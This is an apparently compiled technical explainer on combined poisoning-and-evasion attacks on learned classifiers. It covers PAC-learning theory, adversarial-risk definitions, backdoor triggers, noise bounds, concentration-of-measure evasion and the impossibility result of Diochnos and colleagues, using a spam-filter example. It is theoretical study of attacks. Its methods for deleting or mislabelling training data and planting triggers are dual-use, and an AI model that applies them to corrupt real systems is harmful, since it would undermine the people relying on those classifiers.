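# Combined poisoning and evasion attacks on a learned classifier

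## What is a combined poisoning and evasion attack?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. A learning algorithm usually produces the sorting rule from examples labeled with the right answers. An adversary can corrupt some of these examples before training, which is called poisoning, or alter the inputs that the trained classifier has to sort, which is called evasion. In a combined attack, one adversary does both and plans the poisoning with the evasion in mind. Theory papers use the term "hybrid attack" for the same thing.

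Spam filters are a good running example because spammers write part of the training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described an attack on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate training mail, then combines the scores of a message's most indicative words into one number between 0 and 1. A message that scores up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is "unsure". The attack added messages containing an entire dictionary to the spam in the training set. This gave ordinary words high spam scores, and about 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter almost useless. This is pure poisoning because the attack didn't alter the mail that arrived later. In pure evasion,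 which is older, spammers leave the filter alone and reword their spam until it gets through.

A combined attack uses poisoning and evasion together. Nelson and colleagues assumed that attack messages always enter the training set as spam, but they noted that attack messages labeled as legitimate could do more. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and an unusual word appears in five of each. The SpamBayes formula gives that word a neutral raw score of 0.5. If the spammer gets 45 innocent-looking messages containing the word into the training set as legitimate, its raw score drops to about 0.09. The spammer then adds the word to real spam, along with any other words from those 45 messages. Neither the poisoning nor the added words would achieve much alone.

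### Learning when nobody interferes

Measuring the damage requires a standard for learning without an adversary. The usual one is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Inputs x arrive at random from a distribution D, and a function c, the true concept, gives each input its correct label. The learner knows neither D nor c. It receives a training sample S of m independent draws from D, each with its correct label, and outputs a function h, the hypothesis, which serves as the classifier. The risk of h is the chance that it mislabels a fresh input:

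Risk(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

A class of concepts is PAC learnable if some learner, given enough examples, reaches risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every true concept in the class and every distribution D. In the name PAC, "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. The δ is needed because any sample can be unrepresentative by chance. Most of the theory also assumes realizability, which Diochnos (2026) defines in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* to mean that the hypotheses available to the learner include the true concept, so a perfect answer exists.

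How many examples are enough? Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, gives the classical answer for a finite set H of hypotheses. A learner that outputs any hypothesis agreeing with the whole sample succeeds once

m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose the true rule is "spam if the message contains at least one word from a blacklist", where the blacklist is an unknown subset of 1,000 words. There are 2^1000 such rules, but the formula uses only the logarithm of that number, so about 14,000 messages are enough for ε = 5% and δ = 1%.

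Many classes are infinite, so counting hypotheses does not work for them. The replacement is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Take threshold rules on a line, which answer 1 from some point t upwards and 0 below it. They can give a single point either label. With two points, no threshold gives 1 to the lower and 0 to the higher, so the VC dimension is 1. For straight-line boundaries in the plane it is 3. As Gourdeau sets out, the number of examples that a class of VC dimension d needs grows like d/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, and the bound holds from both sides: that many examples are enough, and no learner manages with substantially fewer. A finite VC dimension therefore means that a class is learnable.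 (This theory has not explained why very large neural networks generalise as well as they do, so it is a poor guide to how any particular network will behave.)

All these guarantees assume that the training examples and the test inputs come from the same source and that no attacker has altered them. Poisoning violates this assumption by tampering with the training data, and evasion by changing the test inputs.

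### One adversary, two moves

A poisoner can add, remove or replace training examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) also allows deletion. Deletion is hard to spot because the remaining data contains nothing false. It is one form of clean-label poisoning, in which every example left in the training set has its correct label. Poisoning also differs from ordinary noise in the data. According to Diochnos, a poisoner has a budget fixed in advance and chooses which examples to target, whereas noise affects examples at random.

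An evader leaves the training set unchanged and moves a test input x to a point x̃ whose distance d(x, x̃) from x is at most b, the evasion budget. The choice of d depends on the data. For email, d could be the number of words added or removed, and for images, the Euclidean distance between the two lists of pixel values.

The combined attack of Diochnos and colleagues strings these together in a fixed order:

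1. The learner's owner collects an honest sample S of m labelled examples.
2. The poisoner A₁, who knows D and c and sees S, turns it into a corrupted sample S̃. The poisoner also records a "state" st, which is any information worth keeping for later.
3. The learner L trains on S̃ and outputs the classifier h.
4. A fresh test input x arrives from D. The evader A₂, who knows D, c, h and st, moves x to x̃.
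5. The attack succeeds on this input if h gives the wrong answer at x̃.

The order matters because it determines what each attacker knows. The poisoner has to commit before h exists and before anyone has drawn the test input, while the evader acts last and sees everything. In principle, an evader with unlimited computing power and a full view of h could find the weak spots in h without the state. The state is more useful to a weaker evader, who may need to know which words the poisoner prepared.

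*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies a stronger poisoner, who knows the particular test input in advance and can tailor the corruption to it. Such a poisoner may not need an evasion attack as well.

With the moves in place, the formal definition is short. A problem with inputs of dimension n is PAC learnable under a class of combined attacks if there are a learner L and a sample size m(ε, δ, n) such that, for every ε and δ, every true concept c, every distribution D and every pair (A₁, A₂) in the class,

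Pr[AdvRisk(h) > ε] ≤ δ, where (S̃, st) = A₁(S) and h = L(S̃).

AdvRisk(h), the adversarial risk, is the probability over a fresh x that h is wrong at the point x̃ to which A₂ moves x. The outer probability is over the random draw of the sample and any randomness in the poisoner or the learner. The definition fixes the learner before the attackers, so one algorithm has to withstand every pair of attackers in the class, including a pair designed against it.

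The simpler attacks are special cases of this definition. If A₁ doesn't change the sample, then S̃ = S and the definition reduces to PAC learning under evasion. If A₂ doesn't change any input, then x̃ = x, the adversarial risk becomes ordinary risk, and the definition reduces to PAC learning under poisoning. If neither changes anything, it reduces to Valiant's definition of PAC learning. Diochnos and colleagues prove that when both phases are active, no number of examples is enough to satisfy the definition for some easily learnable problems, even if both budgets are small.

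### What counts as a wrong answer

Step 5 hides a choice. Once the evader has moved x to x̃, the classifier's output h(x̃) could be wrong about the new point or wrong about the old one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separated the definitions that earlier papers had used more or less interchangeably. Two of them matter here:

- Error-region risk is the chance that some x̃ within distance b of x has h(x̃) ≠ c(x̃).
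- Corrupted-input risk is the chance that some x̃ within distance b of x has h(x̃) ≠ c(x).

If no move within the budget changes the true label, then c(x) = c(x̃) and the two are equal. People usually assume this for photographs, where altering a few pixels does not turn a dog into a boat. The assumption is less reliable for other data, such as handwritten digits, where Gourdeau notes that a small stroke turns a three into an eight.

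A classifier on a line shows what happens when small moves do change the label. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the true label be 1 from 0.5 upwards, and let the evader move any input by up to b = 0.1. Suppose the learned threshold sits slightly too high, at 0.52. The error region, the set where h and c disagree, runs from 0.5 to 0.52. Error-region risk is the probability of that set after widening it by b on each side, as Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, express it. Widening gives the stretch from 0.4 to 0.62, and so a risk of 0.22. For corrupted-input risk, the vulnerable inputs are those with true label 1 that can drop below 0.52 (from 0.5 to 0.62) and those with true label 0 that can rise to 0.52 (from 0.42 to 0.5), which makes 0.20. Other thresholds work the same way:

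| Learned threshold | Ordinary risk | Error-region risk | Corrupted-input risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (perfect) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.201 | 0.20 |
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The corrupted-input column stays the same until the threshold is off by more than b, so a perfect classifier scores no better there than one that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs. The error-region column starts at zero and jumps to 0.201 as soon as the classifier is wrong anywhere near the boundary. A combined attack exploits this jump. The poisoner has to create only a very small error region, and the evader can then move a fifth of all inputs into it.

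The gap can be much wider than this. For example, the true rule might answer 1 only when five particular yes-or-no features are all present, while the learned rule wrongly requires those five plus 45 more, with all inputs equally likely. Six changes can then move any input into the error region. Adding whichever of the five true features are missing takes at most five changes and makes the correct answer 1, while the learned rule almost always still outputs 0. In the rare case where it outputs 1, removing one of the 45 extra features changes its output to 0. At the same budget, the corrupted-input risk is only about 3%, by the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues in the 2018 paper, so the second measure makes a bad classifier look robust. It can also make a perfect classifier look highly vulnerable. Gourdeau gives the example of parity functions, whose label flips whenever one of certain bits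 flips. With a budget of one bit, the true concept has a corrupted-input risk of 1, and under uniform inputs a constant answer has a lower risk.

For the spam filter, error-region risk seems the right choice. If a spammer edits a message until it is an innocent note, a filter that lets it through has made no mistake. Corrupted-input risk fits cases where the altered input is a damaged record of something else, such as a smudged cheque, and the goal is to classify the original correctly. It also has a practical advantage, because computing it on a sample requires only the sample's labels, while error-region risk requires the true labels of points that nobody has labelled. The definition of a combined attack accepts either measure. The impossibility theorem uses error-region risk and depends a good deal on that choice.

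### Two budgets with no common unit

How an adversary should divide effort between poisoning and evasion is hard to define, because the two budgets are in different units. The poisoning budget is a number or share of training examples. Gao and colleagues count changed examples, while *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) fixes a fraction η of the sample that the adversary may replace. The evasion budget is a distance, such as three altered words, which can't be added to 1% of a training set.

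Limiting even one side of the attack can take several numbers. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) limits the adversary in four ways: how many training examples may change, how far each one's features may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. Counting only the examples can mislead. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, one set of attack emails made up 2% of the messages but contained more than six times as many words as the entire original training set.

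An adversary can compare pairs of poisoning and evasion budgets by the test risk they produce. A trade-off curve contains all the pairs that produce the same risk, and "splitting a budget" means picking a point on that curve. In the line example, suppose the learner puts its threshold at the lowest training example labelled 1, which is very nearly 0.5 when the honest sample is large. A poisoner who deletes every example between 0.5 and 0.5 + λ removes about a fraction λ of the sample and pushes the threshold up to about 0.5 + λ. The error-region risk is then λ + 2b. To reach a risk of 0.22, the adversary can delete 2% of the data and move inputs by 0.10, delete 10% and move them by 0.06, or delete 22% and not move them at all. Each extra percentage point of deletion reduces the distance needed by 0.005.

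Under corrupted-input risk, the same attack has a different curve, and the risk is the larger of 2b and b + λ. At b = 0.11, evasion alone produces a risk of 0.22, and deleting up to 11% of the data adds nothing. How much a given amount of poisoning raises the risk therefore depends on the definition of a mistake as well as on the learner and the data. It also depends on the dimension, since a line is about the least favourable space for an evader, whereas in many high-dimensional spaces a small error region lies close to almost every input.

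Rose and Oprea use the defender's counterpart of the curve, which they call the robustness region. It contains every combination of limits within which a given prediction provably stays the same. Earlier certificates typically gave one number along one axis. Rose and Oprea's adversary corrupts the training set and a particular test input jointly, so the poisoning can depend on that input, unlike in the 2019 definition.

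### Backdoors

The most familiar combined attack is the backdoor, which the spammer with the unusual word was building. The poisoner plants training examples that contain a trigger, a fixed pattern such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so that the classifier learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. At test time, the evader adds the trigger to any input they want misclassified. In the notation above, st is the trigger, and A₂ makes the same change every time without having to study h.

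Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody class backdoors as special forms of hybrid attack in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks*, a later version of the 2019 paper. NIST goes further and describes them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Taken literally, that description is too narrow, because an evader in a general hybrid attack can change each input differently. The description probably reflects how much of the experimental work concerns triggers. A fixed trigger gives the evader less freedom but is more convenient, because the adversary poisons the training data once and can then reuse the trigger on any number of inputs, provided the classifier could learn it from that data.

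## How much harm can each budget do alone?

A combined attack matters only if it does more damage than poisoning and evasion would do separately. The two attacks differ greatly in how much damage they do alone. A poisoner can force an error roughly proportional to the share of the data that is corrupted. An evader's damage depends far more on the dimension of the inputs, and in high dimensions even a classifier with a tiny error can have a misclassified point near almost every input.

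### Poisoning without evasion

Theorists studied corrupted training data long before anyone called it poisoning, under the name of noise. The mildest model is random classification noise, where each label flips with some probability η below one half. More data cures this. For a finite set H of hypotheses that contains the true concept, Diochnos proves that a learner can simply pick the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements with the sample. It reaches risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

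m ≥ 2 · ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε² · (1 − 2η)²).

Learning the spam blacklist drawn from 1,000 words takes about 14,000 clean messages for ε = 5% and δ = 1%. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, the formula gives about 1.55 million messages. The learner can still reach any target for ε and δ with enough messages.

In the malicious noise model, which goes back to Valiant, an adversary gets a turn with probability η at each example and may replace both the input and the label. Kearns and Li (1993) proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learner can guarantee a risk below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). The proof, which Diochnos restates for a single stream of examples, needs only two concepts and two inputs. The concepts c₁ and c₂ agree on an input u and disagree on an input v. The distribution gives u probability 1 − ε and v probability ε, so a classifier that gets v wrong has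 a risk of at least ε. On every turn, the adversary supplies v with the wrong label. The learner then sees v with its right label at rate (1 − η)ε and with its wrong label at rate η. At η = ε/(1 + ε) these rates are equal, so the training data have the same distribution whether c₁ or c₂ is true, and a larger sample doesn't help the learner tell them apart.

In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) also let the adversary see the whole sample and choose which examples to replace, on average a fraction η of them. With the same two inputs, suppose v has probability 2η and this nasty adversary relabels half of its copies. This uses up the budget and makes v appear equally often with each label, so no learner can guarantee a risk below 2η. The malicious adversary did worse because its turns fall on random examples, most of which are copies of u, while the nasty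 adversary can use each change to replace true evidence about v with false evidence. With 5% of the data corrupted, no learner can guarantee a risk below about 5.3% under malicious noise or 10% under nasty noise.

Bshouty and colleagues also proved that the 2η lower bound is tight. Any class of finite VC dimension can be learned to risk 2η + Δ, for every Δ > 0, from a number of examples polynomial in 1/Δ, although the learner may need an impractical amount of computation. The number of replaced examples is random in their model, but it stays close to ηm in a large sample, so a poisoner with a fixed budget of ηm examples is nearly the same adversary. This makes 2η a fair baseline for the average error that poisoning alone can cause. For example, poisoning 1% of the data can cause a risk of about 2%.

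A poisoner who can only delete examples still does harm proportional to the budget. Diochnos and colleagues show that if two concepts differ on a region of probability λ and the poisoner deletes every example there, the learner has a risk of at least λ/2 for at least one of the concepts.

### A poisoner who knows the test input

These floors concern the error averaged over all test inputs. A poisoner who wants one email misclassified can use the whole budget on that email. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody showed that learning is still possible under this kind of targeting as long as the number of changed examples grows more slowly than the sample. If the poisoner can change a constant fraction of the examples, the expected error goes to 1 on some problems.

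The harm a poisoner can do with a constant fraction η of the training set depends on the VC dimension d. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke and colleagues proved that the best achievable error is of order dη when a perfect hypothesis exists. To see where the factor d comes from, suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way, all but one of them have probability slightly below η, and the last has the remaining probability. A poisoner who knows which rare input will come up at test time can replace every copy of it in the training set. The learner then has no information about that input's label and is wrong about half the time. Since this works for each of the rare inputs, the error is about (d − 1)η/2. An untargeted poisoner with the same budget would have to choose in advance which single input to erase.

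Voting gives an upper bound of the same order on the error. The learner splits the sample into 4ηm blocks of 1/(4η) examples each, trains a classifier on each block, and takes a majority vote. The poisoner can touch at most a quarter of the blocks, so it can change the vote on x only if at least another quarter of the block classifiers are wrong about x without any poisoning. A good learner's expected risk is about d divided by the number of examples, which is 4dη here, so on average the poisoner can change the vote on at most a fraction 16dη of inputs. When the budget is a vanishing fraction of the sample, η and the error both go to zero, in line with the positive result of Gao and colleagues.

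With d = 100 and one example in 10,000 corrupted, targeting raises the error from about 0.02% to something on the order of 1%, solely because the attacker knows the test input.

Poisoning can do more harm in the agnostic setting, where no hypothesis is perfect and the best one has error OPT. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner there is an attack that raises its error to at least 2 · OPT. For example, suppose there is only one input, and its two possible labels are almost equally likely. A deterministic learner must switch from one answer to the other at some particular mix of training labels. If the unpoisoned mix is close to that point, a poisoner who knows the test label can shift the mix to whichever side produces the wrong answer, raising the error from an unavoidable 50% or so to about 100%.

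The remedy is to place the switching point at random within a distance w of one half. The poisoner can shift the mix by only η, so the attack works with probability about η/w. The random placement adds an error of order w, because the learner will sometimes pick the less common label. The sum of η/w and w is smallest when w is about √η. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren, Moran and colleagues (2025) proved that in general the best achievable excess over OPT is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that only randomised learners achieve it. Their guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the learner's random bits. The one-input example suggests why, since a poisoner who can see the switching point still can't shift the mix past it when it is too far away.

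### Evasion without poisoning

An attacker who can only evade must rely on the errors the classifier makes without poisoning. The harm they can do depends on how far a typical input lies from the region where those errors occur. In many high-dimensional spaces this distance is small because of concentration of measure, a phenomenon in which almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely small.

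Concentration usually means that any set containing at least half of the probability, widened by a modest distance, covers nearly everything. Error regions are much smaller, but *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* extends the result to them with a short argument. Let E be an error region of probability α, and let b₁ be a distance such that widening any set of probability at least one half by b₁ covers more than 1 − α. Then widening E by b₁ covers more than half of all inputs. If it did not, the inputs left out would have probability at least one half, and widening them by b₁ would cover more than 1 − α and so overlap E. Some left-out input would then lie within b₁ of E, which is a contradiction. Widening by a further distance b₂ then raises the covered share from one half to 1 − β.

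Diochnos and colleagues turn this into a formula for a broad class of spaces called normal Lévy families. They measure distance so that a typical input has length about n, the dimension. If the error region has probability at least α, an evader can move all but a fraction β of inputs into it with a budget of

b = √(n/k₂) · (√ln(k₁/α) + √ln(k₁/β)),

where k₁ and k₂ are constants of the family. This is the expansion lemma. It covers uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres and cubes. It also covers any distribution with independent features, provided distance means the number of features changed. The budget grows like √n while the inputs themselves have length n, so the relative size of the change shrinks as the dimension rises.

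For Gaussian inputs an exact version exists. Let each of the n coordinates be an independent standard normal variable, and let Φ be the normal distribution function. An error region of probability α then lies within a distance

Φ⁻¹(1 − β) − Φ⁻¹(α)

of all but a fraction β of inputs. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s by which half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) expand more slowly than any other set of the same probability. For a half-space only one direction matters, and along any one direction Gaussian inputs have a spread of 1, whatever n is. The length of a typical input, meanwhile, is about √n.

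| Probability of the error region | Distance that covers half of inputs | Distance that covers 99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |

In 10,000 dimensions a typical input has length 100, so these distances are also percentages of that length. Making the classifier ten million times more accurate doesn't even double the distance that the evader needs to cover 99% of inputs. (The same insensitivity is what makes a very small amount of poisoning valuable to an evader.)

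A learner could still try to defend itself by collecting so much data that the error region becomes unimaginably small. The expansion lemma shows how much data that would take. Suppose the learner has m Gaussian examples, and pick two half-spaces c₁ and c₂ that disagree on a region of probability 1/(100m). With probability at least 0.99, no training example falls in the region, and the learner cannot tell which concept is true. At every point of the region its classifier is wrong under one of the two. For at least one of the concepts, then, the learner ends up with an error region of probability at least 1/(200m), and this happens with a probability above 0.49. By the Gaussian formula, 99% of inputs lie within 2.33 + √(2 · ln(100m)) of that region. If the evasion budget is a fraction ρ of the typical length √n, the learner can withstand it only if ρ√n is smaller than this distance. When ρ√n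 is above 2.33, that means

m ≥ (1/100) · exp((ρ√n − 2.33)²/2).

Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for normal Lévy families in general, a learner facing an evader needs at least 2^Ω(ρ²n) training examples, where the evasion budget is ρn on their scale. This bound holds even if the learner only has to keep adversarial risk below 90% about half the time. With ρ = 10%, the formula gives no useful bound in 2,500 dimensions, about 60 billion examples in 10,000 dimensions, and more than 10^65 in 40,000. Without an evader, on the order of 100,000 examples would reduce the risk to 10% in 10,000 dimensions.

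For half-spaces, the learner's situation is worse than the bound implies. Unless the learned boundary matches the true one exactly, the error region comes arbitrarily close to almost every point of the true boundary, so the evader only has to move an input to the true boundary. With Gaussian inputs and a true boundary through the origin, a budget of 2.58 is enough for 99% of inputs at any sample size. Diochnos and colleagues note that robust learning is impossible in such cases with exact real numbers, but their argument doesn't depend on this. Real computers store numbers to finite precision, which makes the class of half-spaces finite, so a learner with enough data would find the exact answer. The exponential bound still applies to that learner.

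They also left open how small the evasion budget can be while the number of examples needed still grows faster than any polynomial in n. Their result needs a budget slightly above √n. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, settles this question for monotone conjunctions, which are rules that output 1 only when every feature on some list is present. When inputs are uniform n-bit strings and the evader can flip b bits of an input, a robust learner needs at least 2^(κb) examples for any κ below 2, once b is large enough.

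Suppose b = 10 and n = 1,000, and let c₁ and c₂ be conjunctions of 20 features each, with none in common. Each outputs 1 on about one input in a million, so a sample of 363,000 examples has an even chance of containing only examples labelled 0 under both rules. The learner cannot tell from such a sample which rule is true. More than half of all inputs have at least ten of the 20 features that c₂ requires. The evader can switch on the missing ones so that c₂ outputs 1, while c₁ almost certainly still outputs 0. Whatever the learner outputs on the altered input is wrong under one of the two rules. Gourdeau shows that the expected risk is at least 5/48, or about 10%.

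The general bound is very weak in this example, since ρ²n is only 0.1 when the evader can flip 10 bits out of 1,000. However, it covers many more classes and distributions, and it drives the adversarial risk close to 1 instead of to a modest constant. For conjunctions, the thesis places the threshold at about log n bits, far below √n. A polynomial number of examples is enough against a budget of that order. A short conjunction is true often enough for the learner to identify it exactly, and a long one is so rarely within log n flips of being true that missing some of its features does little harm. This positive result covers every distribution in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

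That condition on the distribution matters, because Gourdeau also proves that if the distribution can be arbitrary, no non-trivial class is robustly learnable, even against an evader who flips a single bit. Suppose the true label is either the first bit or the second, and the two bits are equal in all natural data. No sample can show which rule is correct, but flipping one of the bits makes the two rules disagree on every input. Evasion alone can therefore make learning impossible. The example is rather contrived, because the evader wins by creating inputs that never occur naturally, and Gourdeau questions whether it is fair to demand good performance on inputs whose duplicated features disagree. This makes it easier to dismiss than the results for uniform and Gaussian inputs.

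These bounds all use error-region risk. Under corrupted-input risk, robust learning often needs only polynomially more data than ordinary learning. The bounds also concern mathematically convenient distributions, and nobody has proved that photographs or recorded speech concentrate in the same way. The exponential bound shows what can happen in high dimensions, but it gives no estimate for any particular image classifier.

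### Attackers with limited computing time

Concentration of measure guarantees that a misclassified point exists near almost every input, but it gives no method for finding one. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* applies concentration to poisoning by treating the m training examples as m coordinates. Suppose a deterministic learner misses its risk target with probability δ on unpoisoned data. A poisoner can then reduce the learner's chance of meeting the target to γ by replacing at most √(m · ln(1/(δγ))) examples with other, correctly labelled ones. If the blacklist learner with 14,000 messages really misses a 5% risk target 1% of the time, 359 replacements reduce its chance of meeting that target from 99% to 1%. But the proof only shows that suitable replacements exist, and an exhaustive search for them would take exponential time. Perhaps a defender could rely on that difficulty,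 as cryptographers do.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, showed that this hope fails in the same model. Their poisoner runs in polynomial time and handles the training examples one by one, without knowing what comes later. At each step it estimates the chance that training will end badly, by completing the sample at random many times and running the learner on the results. Then it follows three rules:

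1. If some correctly labelled example would raise that chance by at least τ, which is about 1/√m, put it in.
2. If the example that actually arrived would lower the chance by τ or more, replace it with one that does not.
3. Otherwise leave the example alone.

The untouched steps move the chance up or down by small amounts that mostly cancel out. Each replacement raises the chance by about τ, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the poisoner can make only about 1/τ of them. The attack therefore needs on the order of √m replacements. It treats the learner as a black box, but it must know the true labels and be able to draw fresh inputs from the distribution. If the classifier starts with a constant error, the same procedure, applied to the features of a test input instead of the examples of a training set, finds misclassified inputs by changing about √n independent features.

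The weak point is the starting probability. The guarantee on the average number of replacements is

(2/δ) · √(m · ln(2/γ)),

with δ and γ as before. For a learner that fails half the time, this gives about 1,090 of the 14,000 messages. For one that fails 1% of the time it gives about 54,000, which is more than the whole training set. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed this weakness. Their algorithm judges each replacement by the factor by which it multiplies the chance of a bad outcome, where the earlier one looked at the amount it added. When the chance is tiny to begin with, an additive rule may see nothing worth acting on while an honest example reduces the chance to zero. A multiplicative rule catches that. The new attack matches the √(m · ln(1/(δγ))) of the existence proof up to a constant factor, and it runs in polynomial time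 whenever δ is at least one over some polynomial in m.

An efficient attacker seems to need to choose its test queries based on earlier results. Etesami and colleagues proved that an attacker who fixes all its queries in advance needs exponentially many of them. Random sampling around the original point almost never finds a suitable point, even when one is close by.

These attacks amplify a failure that already had some chance of happening, so they are consistent with the finding that learning survives any poisoning budget that grows more slowly than the sample, as √m does. Etesami and colleagues note, in discussing defences that bound a classifier's risk, that the attacks raise the probability of a bad event but don't necessarily raise the risk without limit. In the blacklist example, the bad event is a risk above 5%, so the victim may end up with a filter that is only slightly worse than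 intended. For a targeted attack, the bad event is a mistake on the chosen input. Voting over k blocks makes that mistake very unlikely on unpoisoned data, with a probability that falls roughly like e^(−k) for a typical input. The attack then needs about √(mk) replacements, many more than the k/4 that the vote can withstand.

Extra data has a similar effect. If the blacklist learner trains on 28,000 messages instead of 14,000 and still aims for 5% risk, its chance of failure on honest data drops below e^(−700). The existence proof then allows the attack about 4,460 replacements, or 16% of the sample, up from 2.6%. Simply deleting a region would take only about 10%, so the attack no longer has an advantage. In this model, a sample well above the minimum protects the learner far more than limits on the poisoner's computing time, which help little.

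## Why can small amounts of both make learning impossible?

Diochnos and colleagues prove that on some problems that are easy to learn without an attack, an adversary who deletes a small fixed share of the training examples and then moves the test inputs can push the adversarial risk above 90%, however much training data there is. The deleted share, λ, can shrink as the dimension n grows, provided it stays above one over some polynomial in n; their example is 1/n^10.

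The spam filter with the unknown blacklist shows how this can happen. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains the word "refinance" and no other blacklisted word, and the poisoner deletes all such messages from the training set. Every remaining message has the same label whether or not "refinance" is on the blacklist, so the learner has to guess. If it wrongly leaves the word off, the filter misclassifies only one message in 1,000, but an adversary can turn any message into one of those mistakes by removing the other blacklisted words and adding "refinance". If the learner wrongly puts the word on the list, the same edit turns any message into an innocent one that the filter blocks. A larger training set doesn't help, because the poisoner deletes the same fraction of it.

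### The proof

The general theorem requires the inputs to come from a normal Lévy family, so that even a small error region lies close to almost every input. It also requires the concept class to contain pairs of concepts that differ on a region of roughly any chosen probability, down to exponentially small ones. Half-spaces meet this second condition. For example, if two boundaries pass through the centre of a Gaussian distribution at an angle of 1.8 degrees to each other, the half-spaces disagree on 1% of inputs. Conjunctions on uniform bit strings also meet it, since adding a k-th required feature to a rule that already requires k − 1 changes the label of one input in 2^k.

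The proof then takes four steps:

1. Choose two concepts c₁ and c₂ that differ on a region Δ of probability about λ.
2. The poisoner deletes every training example in Δ. The remaining examples have the same labels under c₁ and c₂, so the learner receives the same corrupted sample whichever concept is true. Even the number of missing examples gives nothing away.
3. The learner outputs a classifier h. At every point of Δ the two concepts give different labels, so h is wrong under at least one of them. The error regions of h under c₁ and under c₂ therefore cover Δ between them, and at least one has probability λ/2 or more.
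4. By the expansion lemma, the evader can move 99% of inputs into an error region of that size with a budget of order √(n · ln(1/λ)), on a scale where a typical input has length n.

Steps 2 to 4 do not depend on the sample size m. Even infinitely many examples from outside Δ would give the learner no information about the labels inside it.

In step 3, h may be bad for c₁ after one sample and bad for c₂ after another. But it is bad for at least one of them after every sample, so the learner fails at least half the time for one of the two concepts. This rules out PAC learning even with δ = 0.49, the value in the theorem.

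A learner that knows the input distribution could notice the hole in a large sample, but it still wouldn't know the missing labels, and its classifier has to label inputs there anyway. The theorem doesn't cover classifiers that may decline to answer. However, an evader could move almost every input to a place where such a classifier declines, and that may do enough damage.

Deleting other people's data is often harder than adding to it, but a poisoner who can only add examples can get the same effect by adding a copy of each example in Δ with the opposite label. The sample then contains each of these inputs with both labels, whichever concept is true. This requires the same number of changes, but the attack is no longer clean-label.

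### What each attack contributes

With λ = 0.01%, deletion alone creates an error floor of 0.005%. This technically rules out PAC learning, which requires that the learner can reach every positive ε, but a filter that is wrong on one message in 20,000 is still excellent. The theorem is interesting because learning fails even at ε = 0.9.

Evasion alone can greatly increase the amount of data needed to learn in high dimensions. But if the class is finite and the learner can see every difference between its concepts, enough data leads to the exact rule, which leaves no error region for the evader to move inputs into. Deleting training data stops the error region from vanishing. It keeps the error at λ/2 or more, and evasion then raises the risk to nearly 1.

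Diochnos and colleagues contrast this with the classical results on malicious and nasty noise, where the adversary must corrupt a constant fraction of the examples. Kearns and Li's two-input argument, for example, needs 47% corruption to rule out a risk below 90%. In the combined attack, the corrupted fraction can go to zero as the dimension grows, and every remaining label is correct.

The deletions matter only when the learner's error would otherwise be below about λ. A class of VC dimension 10,000 typically leaves an error of around 10,000/m after m examples, so a learner with a million examples is wrong on about 1% of inputs even without poisoning. Deleting 0.01% of its data barely helps the evader. With a billion examples, the error without poisoning would be around 0.001%, and deleting the same fraction would keep it at 0.005% or more.

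### The price of poisoning less

For Gaussian inputs, the isoperimetric inequality turns step 4 into exact numbers. An error region of probability λ/2 lies within a distance

b = Φ⁻¹(0.99) + Φ⁻¹(1 − λ/2)

of at least 99% of inputs. The first term is 2.33. As before, the distances are also percentages of a typical input's length in 10,000 dimensions. The last column gives the rough sample size at which the deletions begin to matter, for a class of VC dimension 10,000.

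| Share of examples deleted | Error floor | Distance that covers 99% of inputs | Deletions begin to matter at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.9 | 1 million examples |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5.6 | 10 million |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 6.2 | 100 million |
| 0.0001% | 0.00005% | 7.2 | 10 billion |

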